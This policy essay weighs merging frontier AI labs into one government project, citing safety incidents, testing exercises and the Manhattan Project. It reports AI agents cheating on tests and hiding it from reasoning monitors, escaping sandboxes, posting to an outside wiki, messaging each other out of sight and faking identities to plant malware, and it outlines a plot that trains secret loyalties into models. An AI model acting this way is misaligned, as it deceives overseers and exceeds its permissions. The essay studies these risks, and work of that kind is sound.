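If all labs follow the same safety rules, a mistake in those rules affects all of them. In October 2026, Google described a relevant accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Labs read a model's written reasoning partly to catch bad behavior before it does harm. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61 percent, which might have looked like success.

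Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Other labs can now check their own training for the same fault. Since Google found the error itself, the case is better evidence for publishing mistakes than for having rivals. Still, the accident affected one company's training. A rulebook that required every lab to penalize shortcuts wherever they appeared could have hidden the same warning signs at all of them. In a merged project, the accident could have affected the West's only frontier model, and a project with strict secrecy might never have published it.

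The cybersecurity firm Dreadnode tried a simpler common rule, an instruction not to cheat. Its researchers gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and checked each of the 1,518 runs (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). Without a warning, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. This is good evidence that a uniform rule can help.

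Instructions against cheating worked unevenly, though, and made four models cheat more. Much of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. A regulator who checked only for web searches would have thought the problem nearly solved. Someone, preferably not the rule's author, has to test how a rule affects each model.

### What labs and outsiders find in each other's models

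The best-documented case of labs checking each other is an exercise from the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could run. OpenAI found that:

- Claude was slightly better than OpenAI's best model at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
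- Claude was generally worse at resisting *jailbreaks*, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.
- Claude refused as many as 70 percent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made up more answers.
- OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of *scheming*, or covertly working against instructions, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

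Anthropic in turn tested OpenAI's models and found that some cooperated too readily with misuse. VentureBeat names GPT-4.1 as one of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models support the argument for several labs only moderately. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, so Anthropic mostly confirmed known problems. But Anthropic also tested some situations that OpenAI's tests hadn't covered, such as whistleblowing. Testing Claude also helped OpenAI find errors in its own automatic grader. After OpenAI corrected for those errors in one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3.

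A bigger limitation was that the companies tested models already on sale, so the exercise could improve later models but came too late to stop the release of a dangerous one. By the time they published the results, on August 27, OpenAI had released GPT-5. OpenAI also warned against sweeping comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had built some of its tests around their particular weaknesses.

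By 2026, outside bodies were comparing more labs at once. In February and March, the nonprofit METR assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that assessment, counts 44 incidents of misbehavior. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small *rogue deployments*, meaning AI running without the company's permission. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 of the cases came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it. None of the agents on that list managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all.

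Outsiders can also find what a company hasn't published. In mid-June 2026, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were doing a task that let them read the internet but not write to it. They found a way around the restriction and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and tricks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that independent researchers discovered this activity and OpenAI then acknowledged it. OpenAI had apparently stopped it within a day of finding out. If OpenAI had told the other labs then, they could have looked for similar behavior a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

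As a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark had the knowledge to understand his competitor's mistake and a motive to publicize it. Forethought expects a merger to leave fewer people in that position. Academics and nonprofits would remain, but they usually depend on a company for access. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI had redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property and that a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the records.

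### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that four labs' best models each have a 20 percent chance of containing a dangerous hidden flaw. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four models have a flaw is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. With a single project, both figures are 20 percent.

If one flawed model is enough for a disaster, the four separate labs carry a 59 percent risk of one, and merging them cuts that risk by two-thirds. But if any lab with a sound model can expose a flawed one in time, the risk with separate labs is 0.16 percent, and a merger makes it 125 times as high.

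The truth presumably lies between these extremes. Let *r* be the chance that labs with sound models expose the flawed models before those do serious harm. The four labs' remaining risk, in percent, is then 0.16 + 58.9 × (1 − *r*). This equals the single project's 20 percent when *r* is about 66 percent, so the labs must catch roughly two out of three flaws to be as safe as the merged project. If outside testers catch half of the single project's flaws, its risk falls to 10 percent, and the labs must catch about 83 percent of theirs to match it.

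Nobody knows the value of r, but two-thirds looks high for labs that test each other only after release. Testing before release would raise r, and so would a duty to report incidents. OpenAI says it is working on a framework for when and how to share them. The value also depends on the type of flaw, because a rival has time to expose a model that slowly gives users bad advice but perhaps not one that copies itself out of a data center overnight.

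Common safety rules also change the calculation. If each of four independent labs has a 5.4 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 20 percent. Rules that cut each lab's risk by about three-quarters, to 5.4 percent, would therefore bring the four labs' combined risk down to that of the original single project, even if no lab ever exposed another's flaw. The same rules would make a single project safer too, so this doesn't prove that four labs are better, but it does show how much of the supposed benefit of merging could come from the rules.

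### Flaws that the labs share

The four risks aren't really independent. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the labs share suppliers and training methods. They all use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for getting a desired result and so can also reward it for faking one.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most wouldn't admit it when asked. In Dreadnode's study, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once.

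The escapes from test environments in 2026 also involved more than one lab. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the events that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. Faisal reports that they were supposed to be isolated from each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Then, on July 25, the UK institute began a routine test in which agents had to break into three simulated environments. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest models from another lab.

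That lab was Anthropic, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The counts don't show which company's models are safer, since that depends on how many runs each had. One agent faked identities to plant malicious software. OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the same day, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

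Suppose, as in the theft example, that half of each lab's 20 percent risk comes from a cause that affects all four at once.

| Illustrative case | All have a flaw | At least one has a flaw | Share of flaws that sound labs must expose to match one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs, independent | 0.16% | 59% | 66% |
| Four labs, half of the risk shared | 10% | 44% | 70% |
| Four labs, all of the risk shared | 20% | 20% | None |
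| Single project | 20% | 20% | Not applicable |

Shared flaws barely change the exposure rate the labs need, but they greatly reduce what the labs can gain by exceeding it. Perfect mutual checking would leave a risk of 0.16 percent if flaws were independent, but 10 percent if half of the risk were shared. A common rulebook could raise or lower the risk, because it would probably make each lab less likely to have a flaw but make the remaining flaws more alike.

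This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a lab whose own model cheats can still notice that a rival's model does. Cheating rates also range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent across models, so labs that share the problem can learn from whoever handles it best. A problem that every lab overlooks is more dangerous. Before Dreadnode's study, a US government audit had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the logs it checked from a common hacking test. Dreadnode's rate counts only successful runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that earlier checks had missed a lot of cheating.

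AI may be creating a new blind spot of this kind. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. As long as there are several labs, investigators can use one company's model to examine another's. After a merger, the most capable model available for investigating the project would be the project's own.

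### Rival teams inside one project

A single project could try to keep the benefits of rivalry by setting up competing teams, as the United States did with its two nuclear weapons laboratories. In some ways these teams could check each other better than companies can. OpenAI tested Claude in 2025 through the public API that customers use. A rival team in the same project could examine the weights, training data and code months before release, and it would have no commercial secrets to protect from its colleagues.

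But one director would control both teams' budgets and promotions. A team that found a serious flaw would be asking its own employer to delay, whereas Anthropic loses nothing when it publishes a flaw in GPT. Channels for internal dissent might help, but only if the director respected them. The teams would also tend to become more alike as people moved between them and managers wanted them to use the same tools.

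AI agents could carry mistakes between the teams even faster than people do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks in groups and could see a record of their teammates' attempts. When the record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, but 94 percent cheated after seeing a cheat that the checker had accepted. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

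The habit of cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. These experiments used set tasks, and the rates could be quite different in real research. But if agents did much of a merged project's research from one shared record, a bad habit could reach both teams before anyone noticed it. Separate companies already keep such records apart for commercial reasons.

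To be truly independent, each team would have to do its own pre-training. Two teams that adapted the same pre-trained model would share its flaws, however differently they worked afterward. But separate pre-training would lose much of the benefit of pooling compute. Two equal teams would each have only about 1.25 times the compute of the largest lab, which would reduce the gain from merging the top three labs from eight months to about two. The project would also have to guard two sets of frontier weights.

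## Weighing concentrated power against a slower race

Rival teams inside one project would answer to one director, and whoever controlled that director would control the most capable AI in the West. Forethought considers this the main reason not to merge the labs. Many supporters of a merger accept that it would concentrate power but think racing is more dangerous. Choosing between these views means comparing two disasters that have never happened: an *AI takeover*, in which humans lose control to AI systems with goals of their own, and a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent.

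### How a merger concentrates power

A merged project would have more money, chips and researchers than any current lab, and nobody else in the West would have comparable models. Today, a company that suspects OpenAI's models of favoring OpenAI can switch to Claude or Gemini, so each lab has a commercial reason to show that its AI serves the people who use it. A merged project would have much less reason to show this, because its customers couldn't switch.

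The public would probably also get less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes labs to sell better models sooner and for less. One critic of Forethought's article thought this hardly mattered, since technology eventually spreads and people can wait a few more years. Forethought replied that it was worried about the gap in power, not the delay in benefits, because a large gap, even a short one, makes totalitarian rule more likely.

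It's less obvious that a monopoly would refuse to sell. Another commenter imagined labs that must each spend $10 million before selling a model. A lab that sells alone earns $100 million, but if several sell, competition drives the price down to the running costs and each loses its $10 million. Five labs might therefore all keep their models to themselves, while a monopoly would sell. The commenter thought this unlikely because companies seldom leave a profitable service unsold. But a monopoly could also charge a high price for its weaker models and keep the best ones to strengthen its own position, which is Forethought's concern. Competition doesn't guarantee access either, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed.

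The project and the government would also become more closely tied. The president and senior officials have limited time, so they can involve themselves more deeply in one project than in five. The project would gain resources that no AI company has, but it would no longer be independent of the government. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon over mass surveillance, but the director of a government project might have no right to refuse.

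Finally, fewer outsiders would be able to detect abuse. Finding a hidden bias in a frontier model takes people who know how to build such models, and after a merger nearly all of them would work for the project. To expose abuse, they would have to report their own employer, and perhaps their own government.

Forethought mentions one situation in which a merger would spread power rather than concentrate it. With separate labs, the United States might get so far ahead of China that it could dominate the world, while a merger might slow it down enough for China to remain a counterweight. Forethought gives this scenario little weight because it requires so many things to be true at once.

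### How a small group could seize power

Seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Aschenbrenner relies on this when he lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the reasons to trust a government project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection by letting a leader replace the people he depends on with systems that obey him.

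Exclusive access is the simplest route to seizing power. Suppose a project has a model far better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and only the director and a few officials can use it without restrictions. They could get the work of thousands of experts without persuading thousands of people, and the rest of the government would have nothing comparable to defend itself with. If there are several labs, plotters at one face other labs with nearly equal models. Competition also gives each lab a reason to sell its best model, so potential defenders can get similar abilities. In a merged project, the main barrier would be the project's own access rules.

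A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. It could be as mild as advice that leans slightly toward that group's interests, or it could be a backdoor that lets the group take control of the model. A plot of this kind might go as follows:

1. Someone with enough control over training gives a model the loyalty and trains it to behave normally in tests.
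2. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them.
3. The government and the armed forces adopt these models for more and more of their work without knowing about the loyalty.
4. When the person it serves makes a bid for power, the models help, or simply fail to stop him.

The second step becomes easier as AI does more of the labs' research. A head of state could also openly order that military AI be loyal to him personally, and the people running a government project would find it hard to resist.

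A merger would make a secret loyalty more dangerous because the whole government might run on one family of models, with few independent experts to examine it. But having separate labs puts more people in a position to plant one. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders of any lab have a 2 percent chance of trying. With four labs, the chance of at least one attempt is about 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single project. Four labs would then be as safe as one project only if each attempt were about a quarter as likely to succeed. That seems plausible if the government buys from several labs and they test each other's models, but not if every agency uses the same supplier. Forethought notes that fierce competition between separate labs also gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that might expose him.

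### The case for public control

Power over AI is already concentrated, and voters have little say in who holds it. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a 2026 Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's request fits the same pattern. Whatever one thinks of mass surveillance, a private company set a limit on the armed forces without a public vote.

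Konwinski doesn't want a merger, though. He wants public and philanthropic money to pay for a research commons where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a lab. His example also shows the value of having several labs, because researchers who disliked Anthropic's policy could use another company's model, an option that a merger would remove.

The labs may not stay nearly equal, however. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Its AI would do AI research, which might soon produce superintelligence. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. This position is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*. The scenario is speculative and depends on how fast AI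 progresses, how long that progress continues and whether the project needs outsiders' help to make it. If it happened, one organization would become supreme even without a merger, so the merger would add less danger than it seems to.

A critic of Forethought's earlier article made a similar point. Having several labs spreads power only if more than one of them reaches AGI before any becomes very powerful. Forethought thinks governments could prevent a runaway lead in several ways:

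- Outside overseers could monitor how the leading lab trains and uses its AI.
- The government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.
- It could also require the leader to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as chips.

Forethought expects such measures to make the risk very low if governments carry them out well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful. Rising costs also push toward fewer labs, but not necessarily to just one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two labs can split the revenue and still cover their costs.

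If one organization is going to have that much power, Forethought thinks a government should run it rather than a company. Corporate boards were not designed to exercise political power and have never been tested at it. By default, a private lab's AGI would follow either the chief executive or the company's governance rules. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Even if that didn't happen, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small part of society. Democracies at least have long experience of restraining rulers. Forethought also expects that a government would take over a very powerful private project anyway, in haste and without its allies.

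But the same analysis contains a good argument against public control. A private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the state has far more force, can watch the company and can seize it. Nobody within the country could restrain the state's own project in the same way, though foreign countries might by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Public ownership therefore makes it more likely that somebody will gain supreme power, even though it would make that power less dangerous.

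Forethought would share control among several democratic governments, so that the others could oppose one that became authoritarian. It considers avoiding one-person rule much more important than including every country. Going from one ruler to 100 million people with a say is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and expanding from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. These preferences come from taking the world-government scenario seriously and aren't an overall verdict. They give little support to a merger that the US government alone would control.

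Public ownership can also appeal to people who don't expect superintelligence. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, doubt that the two companies will ever make lasting profits, because models lose their value within months, the best ones are much alike, and free models are only a little behind. They want the government to turn the companies into public agencies if investors give up on them. Congress would oversee the research, as it does at the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or power utilities. The models could be open, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

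Schneier and Sanders's plan is a reasonable way to rescue a useful service, but it doesn't address the danger of a coup. They consider the goal of replacing humans with AGI fanciful, so they don't discuss what a president could do with the country's only superintelligence. Their plan also isn't clearly a merger, since OpenAI and Anthropic could become two agencies and Google would remain private.

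The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials would leave publicly owned AI alone. The Trump administration acquired stakes or special shares in a dozen companies within a year, and it used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With similar stakes in AI companies, officials could press them to change their models' output. R Street also cites a threat by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to revoke broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war.

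The two cases show that officials use the control they have, including against critics, though neither is anything like a coup and the steel decision protected voters' jobs. In ordinary times, elections, courts and the press make a government more accountable than a company. But opponents of a merger fear a leader who would use the project to escape all three, so the government's present accountability only partly answers their concern.

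### The break-even calculation

A merger reduces the total risk only if the fall in the risk of AI takeover exceeds the rise in the risk of lasting dictatorship, once each has been multiplied by how bad it would be. Let T and D be the risks of takeover and dictatorship with separate labs, and T′ and D′ the same risks after a merger. Let w be the badness of a lasting dictatorship divided by the badness of a takeover. The merger is worthwhile if

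T − T′ > w × (D′ − D)

The following numbers are invented, and both cases treat the two outcomes as equally bad, so w is 1.

| Illustrative case | Takeover risk | Dictatorship risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low takeover risk | 10% → 8% | 2% → 5% | 12% → 13% |
| High takeover risk | 40% → 32% | 2% → 5% | 42% → 37% |

The merger raises the combined risk by one percentage point in the low-risk case and lowers it by five in the high-risk case. In both cases it cuts the takeover risk by a fifth and adds three points of dictatorship risk. Two people can therefore agree about what a merger does and still disagree about whether to have one, because their estimates of the takeover risk differ. With these numbers, the merger breaks even at a takeover risk of 15 percent, since a fifth of 15 is 3.

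The break-even point depends heavily on the other assumptions. The next table keeps the three-point rise in dictatorship risk and shows how high the takeover risk with separate labs must be for a merger to be worthwhile.

| The merger cuts takeover risk by | Dictatorship half as bad as takeover | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| A fifth | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
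| Two-fifths | 3.75% | 7.5% | 15% |

The calculation assumes that a merger reduces the takeover risk, but the risk could rise if the merger made China race harder. At a starting risk of 40 percent, an increase of one-twentieth would add two percentage points, bringing the merger's total harm to five points. People who think a takeover likely therefore have the most at stake in whether a merger would slow development or intensify the race.

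A high takeover risk also lowers the chance of dictatorship, because people can impose one only if they keep control of their AI. Suppose the chance of dictatorship, given that humans stay in control, is the same in both cases. In the high-risk case, the merger then raises the chance of dictatorship by about 2.4 points instead of 3, and its advantage grows from 5 points to 5.6.

But a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* suggested that coup attempts could raise the risk of AI takeover. Plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily have people supervise it, so misaligned AI could more easily take power for itself. If the extra coup attempts added one point to the takeover risk, the merger would be worse by two points in the low-risk case and better by only four in the high-risk case.

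Dictatorship could also come from abroad. If a merger lengthened the lead enough to make permanent domination by the Chinese government one percentage point less likely, its benefits and harms would balance in the low-risk case. If China responded by catching up, the merger would look worse. An adviser should therefore ask whether an estimate of dictatorship risk covers only the United States or the whole world.

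### Forethought's verdict and the replies to it

Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI below 10 percent, close to the low-risk case. They call a merger "probably net bad" because they think it would concentrate power enormously and do little to prevent an AI takeover. They think China would probably speed up, and that regulation could limit much of the racing at home. They also hadn't seen a design with checks that looked likely to hold once the project became very powerful.

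They are very uncertain about this verdict and list several ways it could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be secure enough, or regulation will fail to slow the labs. China may lack the chips to respond, or someone may design a project with lasting checks. The danger of takeover may also outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They doubt that it does, but say they haven't modeled the comparison.

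Critics focused on this last point. One argued that the whole case seemed to depend on the low takeover estimate, because power concentration among humans matters only if humans hold the power. That critic wanted neither the Defense Department nor a company to control humanity's future, but would prefer control by almost any human group to an accidental loss of control. Some people put the risk of AI takeover far above 10 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects AI takeover and human extinction by default. He puts the chance of a better future at 25 to 30 percent, and that future would require international coordination and ways to verify that countries keep their agreements.

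Forethought replied that even a much higher estimate of takeover risk wouldn't settle the matter, since a merger might worsen the race with China and regulation might handle the domestic race. That is right. If the takeover risk is 40 percent but a merger would cut it by only a twentieth, the merger gains two points, less than the three points of dictatorship risk it adds. But the critics are right that small changes in the estimates can reverse the conclusion. If a merger would cut the takeover risk by a fifth, its benefit outweighs the added dictatorship risk once the takeover risk exceeds 15 percent, and nobody can reliably tell a 9 percent risk from a 16 percent one.

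Other comments addressed how much a merger would reduce the risk. A single project could be easier to pause because fewer people would have to agree, and one author accepted this. But Hadshar worried more about one misaligned AI with no rivals than about one or more misaligned AIs alongside powerful, well-behaved ones. An alignment researcher had begun drafting a similar article but gave up weighing the benefits, expecting the Trump administration to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. So even people who fear AI takeover more than dictatorship may oppose a merger if they distrust whoever would run it.

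Forethought's most useful conclusion is that how well either arrangement is designed probably matters more than whether there is one project or several. In the low-risk case, if better design held the rise in dictatorship risk to one point instead of three, the merger would be one point better than separate labs instead of one point worse. Whether checks could keep the rise that low over time depends on how the founders build them. Strict rules for separate labs would also lower the 10 percent starting risk, leaving less for a merger to reduce.

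### Disagreements about facts and about values

The calculation depends mostly on how likely an AI takeover is if the labs stay separate, how much a merger would change that likelihood after China had responded, and how much easier a merger would make a coup. These are factual questions. Nobody can measure the answers yet, but experiments could inform some of them. Strong evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power would raise the takeover estimate, and a reliable test for secret loyalties would lower the risk of dictatorship.

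How bad each outcome would be is mainly a question of values. The critic would prefer almost any human rulers to losing control to AI. One of Forethought's authors replied that it isn't obvious whether a human dictatorship is better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. No experiment will settle this, and an adviser's opinion on it deserves no special weight, so it's better to show how the answer changes with w than to choose one value for the politicians who must decide.

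Some disagreements that sound like questions of values are partly factual. Forethought wants a future in which many groups with different beliefs can experiment and learn from each other. One critic objected that nobody would want this pluralism for weapons of mass destruction. Forethought didn't want that either, so the dispute is about whether governments can restrict the dangerous technologies without restricting the number of labs.

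Whether an AI-backed dictatorship would be permanent is also a factual question, and the answer changes w. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, armies split or mass protests broke out, but obedient AI might prevent all of that. If half of the dictatorships in the calculation would collapse within a few decades and do little harm compared with a permanent one, w falls from 1 to about a half, and the break-even takeover risk falls from 15 percent to 7.5 percent. Someone who put that risk at 9 percent would then favor the merger.

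## What the atomic bomb program shows about a single state project

No government has merged competing AI labs, so both sides of the debate argue from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. One general ran it with nearly unlimited money and a large force of counterintelligence agents. The postwar years are just as instructive, because the US government tried to remain the only owner of nuclear technology.

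### One command over many organizations

The Army took over the bomb work in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves commanded it from September. He left the universities and companies intact and contracted the work to them. The University of California ran the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and Monsanto purified polonium in Ohio. Groves therefore combined control and funding, while the people doing the work kept their separate employers.

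The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of US spending on the war, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Construction crews lost 17 to 20 percent of their workers every month, so about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand workers. More than 90 percent of the money went into factories and *fissile material*, the enriched uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode.

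Groves had the money to try several methods at once. His contractors enriched uranium in different ways, and Los Alamos worked on more than one bomb design. Having more than one design saved the plutonium bomb in 1944, when tests showed that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in a *gun-type* bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. The laboratory could switch to *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, because a small group had already been working on it. A single project can evidently correct a large mistake if it has already funded an alternative.

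To keep secrets, Groves divided the work into compartments and told people only what their jobs required. Most workers at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, didn't know what they were making. Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists could discuss the whole bomb, because they couldn't design it otherwise.

### Four spies at Los Alamos

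Counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In one case, agents traced several Southern clergymen's sermons about uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. Agents also went undercover as hotel clerks, gamblers and exterminators, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). An internal history from 1944 concluded that the agents had prevented the loss of any substantial information.

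The atomic bomb program caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*, although at least four Soviet agents worked there. Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified the fourth in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*.

| Spy | Job at Los Alamos | What he gave the Soviets | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British delegation | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb | He confessed in January 1950 |
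| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Sketches of parts for the plutonium bomb | The FBI found him in June 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, 19 when he began | Information about implosion | The FBI had a good idea by the 1950s, the public learned in 1995 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | Unclear | The FBI learned in 1955, the public in 2019 |

Los Alamos National Laboratory judges that Fuchs did by far the most damage. He was a Communist who spied out of conviction. According to the project's own history, its security depended largely on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, which gave little protection against someone with another loyalty. The Americans had also relied on Britain's vetting of him.

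Compartmentalization didn't confine Fuchs to one part of the project either. He had worked on uranium enrichment in New York before moving to Los Alamos, so he could report on two groups that were supposed to know little about each other's work. Seborer also moved to Los Alamos from another site, Oak Ridge. A merged AI lab would probably also move its best people to wherever it needed them.

The Manhattan Project shows that military command and a large security force couldn't keep out the foreign service that tried hardest. It doesn't show that several projects would have kept the secret better. Germany and Japan, the declared enemies, don't seem to have penetrated it, and Britain's separate program leaked first. By October 1941, before Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, an agent in London had given Moscow the British report that a bomb was feasible.

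### How much time the secrets saved

The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that Western scientists who spied may have saved the Soviet program about two years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the time saved, because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen material and redid the work. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gives no figure in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, but thinks the program would have been slower without the spies. They revealed the problem with gun-type plutonium bombs before the Soviets had any plutonium to test. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, followed the American design because its builders were under pressure to finish quickly.

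According to Holloway, Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. With enough of it, the Soviets could have built a gun-type uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, which is much simpler than the plutonium design they stole. Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for how much time espionage saved them. If that guess is right, espionage shortened the American monopoly by a third, from six years to four.

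The secrets saved so little time because building a bomb took mines and factories as well as a design. The Soviet program employed more than 600,000 people in 1951, and about half of them were mining uranium or looking for it. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on his first reactor. The Soviet government was also slow to use the secrets. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the early reports were a trap, and Stalin started a crash program only after Hiroshima.

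A state that stole model weights would already have the finished product, so the theft could erase nearly all of an AI project's lead. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, could have its best design stolen and still keep two-thirds of its lead.

### How Congress cut Britain off

Britain had helped to start the American program. In July 1941 its scientists reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and President Roosevelt heard of their findings that October. The Americans restricted the exchange of information once their work was ahead of Britain's. Roosevelt and Churchill restored the exchange in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which also barred either country from using the bomb without the other's consent. A year later they agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

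Both agreements were secret, and most of Congress didn't know about them when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material and related technical information. It also banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy, as Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND. The act's secrecy rules blocked exchanges on weapons work too. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, reportedly said later that there would have been no act if he had known of the Quebec Agreement.

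Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It had some leverage in the meantime, because it shared control of uranium from the Belgian Congo. In 1948, in return for limited information, it gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and most of that uranium for the next two years. Talks on closer cooperation collapsed after Fuchs confessed. A new act in 1954 allowed a little more sharing, but the two countries didn't resume close cooperation on weapons design until July 1958, after a 12-year break. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

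The break with Britain is a warning for allied projects in which Washington has the final say, such as the partnership Belfield proposes. A president can promise allies access to a model, and Congress can later revoke it, perhaps after a spy scandal involving one of them. The right to withdraw would be of little use to a country that had contributed scientists and money but held no model weights or data centers. The Netherlands and Taiwan would be in a stronger position than Britain was, because the project would need their chipmaking industries for years. Britain's exclusion also led it to start its own nuclear weapons program, although the secrecy was meant to limit the number of such programs.

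### Why a second laboratory opened at Livermore

Until 1952 Los Alamos designed every American nuclear weapon. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was moving too slowly on the *hydrogen bomb*, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. He and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, campaigned for a rival laboratory, and the Air Force supported them. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, objected that a second laboratory would divide scarce talent. The commission gave in to the campaign, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Los Alamos tested the first full hydrogen device two months later, so Teller's complaint was mostly wrong.

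Livermore started badly. Its first two test devices, in the spring of 1953, exploded with only a fraction of the expected force, and the first left part of the test tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, reached about a tenth of the predicted force. A director trying to save money would have had good reason to close the lab.

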